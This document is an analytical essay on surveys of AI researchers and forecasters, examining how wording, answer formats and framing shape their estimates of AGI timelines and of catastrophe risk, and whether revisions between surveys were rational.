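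Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that panelists couldn't choose anything below slow progress, and put the chance of even that much at well under 1 in 1,000. The survey team replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered anything slower, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. On software, at least, Bouchard's estimate looks far too low. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), by May 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could complete programming tasks that take people about three hours with 80% success. But Bouchard was right that the options could influence the answers by suggesting what counts as slow, and that some of the institute's summaries had left out the words "best matching", which the team agreed to add.

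Bouchard also noticed that the team had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, rather than how probable each scenario was. The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, found that the report confused this percentage with two other quantities. For the "rapid" scenario, a footnote described it as the probability that panelists would choose "rapid", and the main text presented it as the probability of rapid progress itself.

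These can differ a lot. Take someone who gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't (numbers close to titotal's). The share they should expect is

0.23 × 86% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%.

That is the best answer because the team scores forecasts by squared error. If it scored them by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the likelier of the two outcomes, so 23% is not the best answer under either method.

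Election forecasts have the same problem. Barnfield et al. point out that turning a predicted vote share into a probability of winning requires knowing the variance of the prediction. In a two-candidate race, a predicted share of 52% means about a 98% chance of winning if the standard error is one percentage point, but only about 58% if it is ten.

It isn't clear which question the panelists thought they were answering. The text was three and a half pages long, mostly scenario descriptions, and didn't end with a reminder of what to estimate. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. If many others gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original 23% may have been roughly right by accident.

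The team worded the question indirectly because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a panel's votes can be counted and the forecasts scored. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking a stubborn panelist to predict the others' answers is useful because it separates that person's views from the panel's. But titotal replied that one number can't separate them. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" may think rapid progress has a 50% chance, or may think the panelists will vote at random.

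Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this, but noted that only a few of the report's 18 questions were about AI progress in general, and that many readers would care about this question most. The team corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". This fixes the description, but doesn't show what the panelists meant. titotal suggested that future surveys ask for the probability directly, then add a question about the panel that can be scored.

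Later surveys were a partial improvement because respondents gave probabilities. In the survey behind *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), they estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to judge each of the same three scenarios the best match. Economists gave the rapid scenario 14% on average. That is the probability of a panel's verdict, but the Forecasting Research Institute, in its summary of the same title, shortened it to a 14% chance of the scenario "materializing".

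In spring 2026, the LEAP team asked for the probability that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and then for the year, assuming that they do. AGI here meant a system that outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. The median expert gave an 80% probability and the year 2050. It would be easy to report this as even odds of AGI by 2050, but 2050 is the midpoint only of the cases in which the panel agrees. Half of 80% is 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, and since the experts' conditional forecast was 75% by 2065, that happens around 2057. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

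During the dispute, the team said LEAP would test how framing affects answers. Such tests matter because, in one of the institute's earlier experiments, switching from percentages to "1 in X" odds greatly changed people's estimates of extinction risk. The institute's 2026 update on AI timelines doesn't report any framing tests.

### What is left of the respondents' opinions

Adamczewski notes in a footnote that when one plot combines answers from different framings, some of the spread comes from the framings, so a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

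Looking at one question in one format avoids this problem. Among people asked when HLMI would become 50% likely, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years. For FAOL, they ranged from 20 to 200 years. Everyone asked a given question read the same text, and these are raw answers, so neither the format nor the curve fitting can have produced the spread. Some of it may come from carelessness, which can't be detected from a single answer. But the sevenfold range for HLMI is much wider than the twofold difference between formats, so most of the variation in the HLMI dates comes from the respondents.

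The typical even-odds date for HLMI is closer to 20 or 40 years away depending on the answer format, and the raw answers give no way to choose between the two. The date 2073 comes from the analyst's statistical choices, and 2843 largely does too. In both formats, before any processing, the 2023 respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years and at least an even chance within 40.

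## How wording changes stated probabilities of catastrophe

The ESPAI's most quoted result may be its probability of catastrophe. In 2023 the median researcher gave a 5% chance that advanced AI will lead to human extinction or something about as bad. The survey team asked for this probability in four ways, and the answers varied much less than the date forecasts did. But the four wordings are fairly similar, and researchers answered all of them with ordinary probabilities. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested a bigger change on college graduates instead of AI researchers, the graduates' median estimate of the chance of human extinction fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

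### Four questions about the worst outcomes

Grace and colleagues asked every respondent to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end of the survey, each respondent also got one of three questions that were more direct, which AI Impacts prints in its FAQ. In the basic version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second version replaces "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third adds a 100-year limit to the basic version.

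| Question, 2023 | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has an extremely bad long-run impact | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control over AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI causes it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

(In one place Grace and colleagues write that the last three shares gave "greater than" 10%. That can't be right for loss of control, because if the median is 10%, no more than half of the answers can be above 10%.)

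Three of the four median probabilities of catastrophe are the same, and the fourth is twice as high, which roughly doubles the odds. By comparison, asking about tasks instead of occupations multiplied the median odds of automation within 20 years by 21, but changing the answer format for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) only about doubled them.

The medians also look more stable than the opinions behind them because people tend to answer in round numbers. AI Impacts notes that the 45th percentile of answers to the direct questions is 5%, the same as the median, so many researchers must have answered exactly 5%. When so many answers share one value, the median can stay there while opinions shift, then jump to the next common value. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% is a better measure of how much the wording matters, and it differs by up to 13 percentage points between wordings.

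Using the mean instead of the median changes the result more than any of the rewordings. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which describes a survey that reused the basic question, reports that the researchers' mean answer was 16.2%. This is more than three times the median because a minority gave very high probabilities.

None of the four questions is about extinction alone. Grace says in the FAQ that some respondents wrote in other outcomes, and that AI researchers seem, anecdotally, to worry more about those outcomes. Headlines about a "5% risk of extinction" therefore go beyond what the researchers said. Some researchers may have been thinking mainly of a future in which people survive but machines make all the decisions.

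### A special case that comes out likelier

Losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe through loss of control can't be more likely than an AI catastrophe of any kind. Yet the median estimate is 10% for a catastrophe through loss of control and 5% for an AI catastrophe of any kind.

Respondents were also concerned about dangers other than loss of control. Asked about a list of scenarios for the next thirty years, 73% thought that AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, warranted substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. These answers measure concern rather than the chance of extinction, but if respondents thought such scenarios could end in extinction or permanent disempowerment, their answers to the basic question should have been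 noticeably higher than their answers about loss of control.

Different people answered the two questions, and their rounding exaggerates the difference between the medians. Of those asked the basic question, 47% gave at least 10%, so the median fell just below the cluster of answers at 10% and was 5%. Of those asked the loss-of-control question, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median was 10%. A difference of four percentage points between the groups thus doubled the median. If both groups had identical opinions, random assignment would produce a four-point gap or larger, in either direction, about one time in ten.

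The 2022 survey makes chance a less plausible explanation, because its medians for the same two questions were also 5% and 10%, though the groups were small (149 and 162 answers). Even if the reversal is real, it need not involve many people. At least 4% of researchers would have given clashing answers (51% + 53% − 100%), whereas the same method gave at least 35% for tasks and occupations.

If the difference needs a psychological explanation, one possibility is that people often find a specific story more believable than the general event that includes it. Tversky and Kahneman found that people thought a deadly flood caused by a Californian earthquake was more likely than a deadly flood anywhere in North America. The phrase "human inability to control" AI also names a cause, so it may bring to mind more supporting evidence ("support" in support theory) than the vaguer "future AI advances".

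The 100-year limit lowered the share of respondents giving at least 10% from 47% to 41%, as it should have. Chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in ninety, so respondents were not simply giving a stock answer to any question that mentioned extinction. The drop is small, which makes sense if respondents expect HLMI around the middle of this century and think the danger will come soon after.

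The answers to the overall-impact question and the basic question are more clearly inconsistent, and the same people answered both. Extinction or permanent disempowerment would presumably count as an extremely bad impact, and the overall-impact question assumes that HLMI will exist, which for most people should make an AI catastrophe more likely. Respondents should therefore have given an extremely bad impact at least as high a probability as extinction or disempowerment. But the mean was 9% for an extremely bad impact and 16.2% for the basic question. And 47% of respondents gave at least 10% to the basic question, while only 38% did so for an extremely bad impact, so at least about 9% must have put extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more and an extremely bad impact below 10%.

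Some of these respondents may have been consistent, since they might regard disempowerment under benevolent machines as merely "on balance bad", or even as good. But the format of the questions probably contributed too. A person with no idea of the answer may put about 20% in each of five boxes, but write 50% when given only one. The order of the questions could also matter, since about half of the respondents had rated eleven worrying scenarios before they reached the direct questions. Grace and colleagues have put the anonymized answers online, so it should be possible to count how often one person's two answers conflict, and to check whether this happens more often among people who rated the scenarios.

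### From 1 in 20 to 1 in 15 million

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and experts estimated the chance of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who gave probabilities as percentages. In a follow-up survey, it asked people from the same sample to give the chance of human extinction in the form "1 in X". They first saw ten examples of chances of different sizes, such as 1 in 2 for a fair coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning over a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming president of the United States. The institute's 2023 report on the tournament gives the medians.

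| Extinction by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| From AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The graduates' 5% is for extinction from any cause, so its match with the AI researchers' 5% is a coincidence. The graduates' 2% for extinction from AI is a closer comparison, though it covers only literal extinction by 2100. The two kinds of figure are easy to confuse. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, first correctly gives the risk from any cause as 6% for the tournament's experts and 1% for its superforecasters, but later recalls the same numbers as the risk from AI. For AI, Grace and colleagues cite medians of 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

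One interpretation of the experiment is that asking for percentages leads people to overstate tiny probabilities. Most people see percentages in weather forecasts and election polls, where the numbers are rarely below 1%. Someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely may pick a small number between 0 and 100, such as 1, 2 or 5. To express one in a million as a percentage, they would have to write 0.0001%, which few people ever do. For this reason, *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends presenting chances below 1% as frequencies, such as 3 in 10,000, which need no decimals. On this interpretation, the second answer is closer to what the graduates believed.

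Alternatively, the examples may have lowered the answers. The median of 1 in 15 million is suspiciously close to the 1 in 10 million that respondents had just seen for a newborn becoming president. Taken literally, the median means that humanity is less likely to end by 2100 from any cause, including nuclear war, pandemics and AI, than a randomly chosen baby is to become president. It's hard to believe that half of the graduates thought this before they saw the list.

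An answer that small also requires extraordinary confidence. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an argument makes a disaster look extremely unlikely, one also has to consider the chance that the argument is wrong. If E is extinction and A means that the argument for safety is sound, then

P(E) = P(E given A) × P(A) + P(E given not A) × P(not A).

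Suppose someone's reasons for thinking AI won't cause extinction have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being mistaken, and that if they are mistaken, the chance of extinction is also only 1 in 1,000. The overall chance of extinction is then at least 1 in a million, which is 30 times the graduates' median for AI of 1 in 30 million. So hardly anyone could defend an answer as low as that median. But this argument doesn't support 2% either, and it doesn't address the actual dispute, which is over what people believed when they wrote 2%, not which answers are defensible.

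The "1 in X" format can confuse people because a larger X means a smaller chance. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* warns that readers comparing 1 in 500 with 1 in 700 may think the second risk is larger because 700 is the larger number. People asked to supply X themselves could presumably make the same mistake.

The team changed the format and added the examples together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A better test would give some people percentages with the same examples (lightning at about 0.0003%) and others the "1 in X" format with everyday examples, such as a 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If only the first group's answers fell sharply, the examples would be the cause.

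Other polling suggests that the public's answers are imprecise even when the question format stays the same. Rethink Priorities (2024) reports that in its earlier work on extinction from AI by 2100, US respondents' median estimate was around 15%, compared with the college graduates' 2%. The different samples probably explain some of that gap. The most common answer was about 1%, which could mean anything from a literal 1% to "practically never".

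Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on AI researchers. In October 2025 Grace knew of no study besides the original that had found the effect. The wording should affect experts less, since many of them had already thought about the subject and most are used to numbers. But the effect is so large that even a much smaller one could matter. On a logarithmic scale, an effect half as big would turn a 5% answer into roughly 1 in 17,000, and one a tenth as big would turn it into 1.3%. Karger told Rodriguez in the 2024 interview that forecasting researchers don't know how to elicit low probabilities, and that the tournament's figures could be too high or too low.

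### Whether researchers who write 5% mean something much smaller

Grace discusses this worry in the AI Impacts FAQ and doubts that it is a big problem for the survey. She first argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, and who feels expected to give a whole number, would naturally write 0% or 1%. She finds it hard to see how that person would get to 5%.

The college graduates' answers are a problem for this argument. They gave 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, but their next answers were odds of one in millions. If the examples misled them, Grace's argument still stands. But it assumes that each person starts with a definite guess and then rounds it, and many people may have no such guess. They may write "5%" to mean "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out", and express the same attitude as 1 in several million after reading a list of chances that small.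 This isn't rounding, and it can happen even when people answer in whole numbers.

Grace also points to the many researchers who gave higher numbers. If 5% really means less than 1%, it is unclear whether 10% means less than 2%, or what 50% means. It would also be strange if one large group put the risk above 10%, another large group put it near zero, and hardly anyone was in between.

This is a better argument, because someone who writes 20% or 50% is unlikely to have a minuscule chance in mind. But it supports the high answers more than it supports the median. On the overall-impact question, 58% of respondents gave at least 5%. If a little over 8% of all respondents gave 5% or more but would on reflection give less than 5%, the median would drop below 5%. How far it dropped would depend on the lower answers. Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers stand for tiny fractions of a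 percent, and correctly says that this doesn't affect the median, but it would if enough of the people who answered 5% moved down to join them.

Finally, Grace argues that if examples of rare events permanently lowered people's estimates, people who think hard about AI risk should come across such examples and end up with lower numbers. But on the direct questions, respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought had a higher median (9%) than those who had given it little or very little (5%).

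One of the published tables shows a much larger contrast than this. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, gave an extremely bad impact a probability above 10%. Those figures can't be right. The groups had 1,113 and 621 people, so together they would account for about 1,000 such answers. But only about 1,030 of all 2,704 respondents gave even 10% or more, which would leave about 30 among the remaining 970. Another table in the same appendix shows a median of 5% both for those who had thought more and for those who had thought less, which would be impossible if 71% of the first group had answered above 10%. It is safer to conclude that the two groups gave the same median on the overall-impact question and somewhat different medians on the direct questions.

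Grace and colleagues acknowledge that worrying about AI may lead researchers to think about it more, rather than the other way round. Researchers who find AI alarming will read more about it, so their higher answers don't show that thinking more leaves a 5% estimate unchanged. Thinking about AI also doesn't necessarily give them practice with small probabilities. A researcher could spend years discussing AI risk with colleagues who all talk in percentages and never have to consider the difference between one in a hundred and one in a million.

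Superforecasters, who have practice with probabilities, gave a median of 0.38% for human extinction from AI by 2100, about an eighth of the AI experts' 3%. This suggests that people who are comfortable with small numbers will write them as percentages, even when that requires decimals. It may also suggest that less practiced people guess too high, although the superforecasters knew less about AI and could be wrong. But 0.38% is about 1 in 260, more than 100,000 times the graduates' 1 in 30 million, so Grace is probably right that the typical AI researcher who writes 5% doesn't mean one in millions. There is much less evidence that such a researcher means 5% rather than 1%.

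### Other surveys with other wordings

The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues came closest to repeating the overall-impact question. It also went to NeurIPS and ICML authors and offered the same five outcomes. Its median for an extremely bad impact was 2%, according to Grace and colleagues, while the ESPAI median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The main difference in wording is that Zhang and colleagues defined human-level AI less strictly, and respondents may have thought that less capable machines would be less dangerous. Or the median may have fallen on a different one of the values where answers cluster. The two surveys put nearly the same question to nearly the same population, yet their medians differed by more than those of any two ESPAI wordings.

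In 2022, Michael and colleagues asked people who publish at computational linguistics conferences whether they agreed that it is "plausible" that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They didn't ask for a probability. Grace and colleagues report that 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. That sounds more sceptical than the ESPAI results, especially since a catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war is easier to bring about than extinction. The results can be reconciled if "plausible" means something like "at least 10% likely", because 41% of the ESPAI respondents gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe within 100 years. But a researcher who puts the risk at 5% would count as worried in ESPAI and might well count as unworried in the computational linguistics survey. The two surveys also sampled different populations, and only 327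 of the 6,323 people eligible for the computational linguistics survey answered.

Asking respondents how optimistic they are can conceal the probability they assign to catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of 216 computer science professors, also cited by Grace and colleagues, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end". Optimists can also worry a good deal. Among the ESPAI respondents who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad one.

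The time horizon can matter much more than it did in the ESPAI. In the interview with Rodriguez, Karger describes a project that brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical, who spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours each on the topic. The concerned group put the risk from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of disasters, including AI halving the human population, the figures were 40% and 30%. The sceptics' answer rose 300-fold, but their two answers are consistent because the second question allows far more time and far more ways for things to go wrong. Such sceptics might therefore say 0.1% in one survey and 30% in another without changing their minds.

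Public statements by individual researchers are even harder to compare. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists several from that year. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction at more than 10% within a decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about 50%, but the cited statement gives no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with Williams but thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown could put the overall risk as low as 35%, if either would remove the danger. All three also chose to speak publicly about the risk, so their estimates don't show what a typical researcher thinks.

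The survey described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* used nearly the same wording as the ESPAI, but its respondents were the audience of a public event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The question differed from the ESPAI's in offering ranges to choose from and adding the word "unimpeded", and it was asked more than two years after the researchers answered theirs. Most of the gap between the audience and the researchers probably comes from who chose to attend, but the results can't separate that from the other differences.

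More recent studies of AI researchers have mostly covered other questions. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers and records their reasons as well as their opinions, which would help show what a person means by a number. Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (November 2026) reports on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favored slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 ESPAI, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted in three years, but the two surveys asked different questions, and neither question yields a probability of catastrophe. A researcher could reasonably favor a slowdown while putting the chance of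 catastrophe at 1%, or oppose one while putting it at 20% because they expect the slowdown to fail.

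## How far the forecasts moved between surveys

The argument against the researchers' forecasts also rests on volatility. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the even-odds date moved 13 years earlier for HLMI, to 2047, and 48 years earlier for FAOL, to 2116. In the six years before that, the HLMI date had moved only one year earlier, while the FAOL date had moved 26 years later. (In one passage Grace and colleagues give 2136 as the 2016 date for FAOL, but the original forecast was 122 years from 2016, which is 2138.)

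The 2023 revisions look very different as dates and almost the same as waiting times.

| Years until | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Change, 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 45 | 37 | 24 | −35% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 122 | 142 | 93 | −35% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 9 | 7 | 4 | −43% |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 20 | 28 | 14 | −50% |

A little of this drop came from the fourteen months that passed between the surveys. Even if the forecast dates had not changed, the two waits for a 50% chance would have shrunk to about 36 and 141 years. The actual waits were about a third shorter than those.

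People who decided that AI was progressing faster than they had thought would make this kind of cut. If progress is one and a half times as fast as they had assumed, every wait shrinks by a third, whether it was 37 years or 142. On this reading, the wording of the question determines how far off the milestone seems, but both groups reacted to the year's events in the same way, which would be strange if they were making up numbers on the spot.

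The match is probably partly luck, though. Between 2016 and 2022, HLMI's wait fell by 18% while FAOL's rose by 16%. Over the full seven years, HLMI's wait fell by 47% and FAOL's by only 24%. The raw medians in the fixed-probabilities format also fell by a larger share for HLMI (from 40 years in 2016 to 20 in 2023) than for FAOL (from 90 to 70). The earlier FAOL dates also come from only 97 answers in 2016 and 202 in 2022. The 2022 date of 2164 may have been unusually late by chance, in which case some of the 48-year drop was a return to normal.

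Grace and colleagues checked the 2023 changes in the fixed-probabilities format with Yuen's test, which compares averages after dropping the most extreme answers at both ends. The forecast wait was 12.5 years shorter in 2023 for HLMI (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) and 37.5 years shorter for FAOL (13 to 62). Differences this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0001 and p = 0.0052). But the interval for FAOL is so wide that its true proportional change could easily have been half or twice that of HLMI.

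### Whether a different crowd answered

The 2023 survey added four venues to the original two, but participants from the added venues mostly held similar opinions. In the 2023 data, the two groups' forecasts differed by about three months on HLMI and six years on FAOL. About 58% of the 2023 participants had published at one of the original two conferences, so including the rest could have moved the combined FAOL date by only two or three years.

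Geography can't explain the 13-year change either. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, so even going from no such respondents to only such respondents would have moved the date by just about 11 years. An influx of new researchers wouldn't have moved the date much, because neither time in the field nor citation count had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts.

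Opinion among AI researchers as a group really did change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The wording doesn't explain the shift, because AI Impacts kept the questions nearly identical. The answer format doesn't explain it either, since even the fixed-years group's 34 years in 2023 was shorter than the 37 years from both formats combined in 2022.

### Which forecasts moved

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, between the two surveys. If those systems caused the shift, forecasts about language should have moved more than forecasts about games or robots. This can be checked against the answers about narrower tasks.

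For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the even-odds date moved one year earlier on average, with 21 tasks moving earlier and 11 later. The published standard error of 0.18 years looks too small, since a standard deviation of 2.0 across 32 tasks implies about 0.35, but even with the larger figure the average is nearly three standard errors from zero. For a task eight years away, a one-year shift shortens the wait by an eighth. Respondents shortened the wait for HLMI and FAOL by a third, so they did not speed up all their forecasts by the same factor.

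Yuen's test, applied to each task, picks out seven that changed at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. All seven moved earlier, and five involve language or speech:

| Task | Years earlier in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 6.1 |
| Answer factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 |
| Run a 5 km city race as a two-legged robot, faster than any human | 3.5 |
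| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy room | 2.7 |
| Translate speech in a new language, learned from subtitled films | 2.7 |
| Answer open-ended questions using the web | 2.3 |
| Build a realistic video of a scene from a new angle | 1.9 |

None of the forecasts for the eight tasks about games changed significantly, and neither did those for folding laundry or assembling LEGO. Among the occupations, the predicted wait for an automated AI researcher fell by 22 years, while the predicted wait for an automated truck driver stayed the same.

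This makes it unlikely that respondents were just reacting to a general mood that AI was speeding up, because such a mood should have affected their forecasts for truck driving and StarCraft too. Their answers changed mostly on the subjects in the news. But the publicity was also about language, so a researcher who had tested GPT-4 carefully and one who had only read the headlines would probably have revised the same forecasts.

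Social influence is harder to rule out. Several famous researchers spoke publicly about rapid progress in 2023, and people have reason to reconsider when a respected colleague changes their mind. But if a thousand people all defer to the same few colleagues, their average contains much less information than the average of a thousand separate judgments. Strong deference should also have pulled the forecasts closer together. Grace and colleagues see no sign of that, and attribute the narrower confidence band around the 2023 curve to the larger sample.

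The answers about catastrophe are further evidence against a simple publicity effect. In 2023, two widely reported open letters warned about the dangers of advanced AI. Yet the mean probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. With samples of 559 and 2,704, a ten-point drop would almost never occur by chance. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the mean in 2016 was also 9%, so the 2022 figure is the outlier.

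The average fell between 2022 and 2023, although the median stayed at 5%. One reason may be that only 73% of the 2022 respondents finished the survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If people who worried about AI were more likely to finish, the 2022 average would have been too high. Or researchers may have become less worried, which they could do while still expecting HLMI sooner.

### How much movement is too much

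A rational forecaster can change their mind often, but can't expect to change it in a particular direction. Someone who gives HLMI by 2047 a 35% chance today, but fully expects to say 50% next year, already has reason to say more than 35%. Today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they are to hold each one.

That doesn't make rises and falls equally likely. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe, and has a 1% chance of making one on each of the remaining 69 days. The chance of winning starts at 50%. Each day without a gaffe raises it slightly, by about half a percentage point at first, and each day there is a 1% chance that it falls to zero. A long run of small revisions in one direction can therefore be rational.

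Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derive a way to measure whether beliefs move too much. For an event with probability p, they define uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. When the probability changes from p to p′, the movement is (p′ − p)². A line of algebra gives

(p′ − p)² − [p(1 − p) − p′(1 − p′)] = (2p − 1)(p − p′).

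The left side is movement minus the reduction in uncertainty. For a rational forecaster, p′ equals p on average, so the right side averages zero, and movement must equal uncertainty reduction on average. No uncertainty is left once the outcome is known, so the expected total movement equals the starting uncertainty.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with a person who watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability falls to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to 0 or 1 after the second toss, for a total movement of 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

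The same arithmetic works for the survey forecasts, but it requires the probability of one fixed event in both survey years. The 2022 curve for HLMI reaches 10% in 2029 and 50% in 2060. A straight line between those points gives 33% for 2047. The real curve is probably slightly above the line, as the 2023 curve is, so 35% is a reasonable estimate. The same method gives about 35% for FAOL by 2116. The 2022 curve for FAOL reaches 10% in 2050, and Adamczewski finds that the 2023 curve reaches 20% in 2051.

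| Event | 2022 | 2023 | Movement | Starting uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI by 2047 | about 35% | 50% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 10% |
| FAOL by 2116 | about 35% | 50% | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 10% |
| FAOL by 2050 | 10% | about 20% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 11% |

On this scale, the 13-year and 48-year revisions are the same size. Each is about a tenth of the movement that a rational forecaster should expect before learning the answer. That is faster than an even pace, since fourteen months is only about 5% of the time between the 2022 survey and 2047. But evidence arrives unevenly, and this period was unusually eventful.

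The FAOL revision is far too small to show that a forecaster was irrational. For an event that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's method requires total movement above 1.64 to reject rationality at the 5% level from a single record. The FAOL revision comes to 0.01. It is also unremarkable because a rational forecaster who starts at 10% can rise to 20% as often as half the time, since the average stays at 10% if the other half of the cases end at zero.

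The revisions moved towards 50%, so uncertainty rose instead of falling. Someone who kept doing this on question after question would eventually fail the test. But doing it once is not unusual, and the person watching the coins does it whenever the first toss is heads.

Dates have no comparable limit. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of changes in an expected value can be rational if the possible values are spread widely enough. A swing from 0.01 to 0.99 and back is rare for a probability, but it means little for a quantity that could be anywhere between −1,000 and 1,000. The midpoint for FAOL moved by 48 years in one year, which sounds damning mainly because of the choice of units. The 2023 curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843, so the change is small compared with the range of dates that respondents took seriously.

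None of this proves that the researchers revised rationally. The theorem is about averages over many revisions by the same forecaster, but the surveys show only one large revision, between two different groups. Differences between the groups add to the measured movement even if nobody changed their mind. Averaging also hides movement, because if half the researchers raise their forecasts by 20 points and the other half lower theirs by 20, the average stays the same. And because the surveys are years apart, they miss any changes that reversed in between.

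Even good forecasters fail the test by a modest amount. In a dataset of more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, Augenblick and Rabin found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People who revised their forecasts too much on one event tended to do so on others. These forecasters had plenty of evidence, so some excess movement in AI researchers' forecasts wouldn't show that the researchers had none.

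### Why earlier advances moved HLMI so little

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060, despite notable progress in AI over that period. AI systems beat top players at six-player poker in 2019. In 2020, they beat the human benchmark on a standard set of Atari games, and OpenAI published GPT-3.

Researchers can reasonably keep the same forecast date if AI progresses roughly as they expected. The wait for HLMI fell by eight years between 2016 and 2022. Six of those years had passed between the surveys, and the forecast date moved two years earlier, so respondents may have thought that AI was slightly ahead of schedule.

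In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, researchers gave earlier dates than in 2016 for 13 of 18 milestones. The forecast for AI writing a bestselling novel moved 24.7 years earlier, and the forecast for AI matching the best human entrants in the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, moved 29.3 years earlier. This happened even though the 2019 question was stricter, requiring someone to achieve the milestone publicly and not just be able to. Statistical tests for these differences gave mixed results. The forecast for HLMI moved later, from 2058 to 2060, when Zhang and colleagues applied the same statistical method to both surveys.

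Among individual respondents, too, those who expected the milestones early were no more likely to expect HLMI early. Each person rated only three milestones, which makes a weak link hard to detect, and a respondent could reasonably think that abilities such as writing essays and playing games don't add up to "every task". Still, if researchers were working out HLMI dates from progress in particular abilities, their milestone and HLMI forecasts should show some connection. The absence of one suggests that many were not doing this, and it is better evidence for weak grounding than the size of the 2023 revision.

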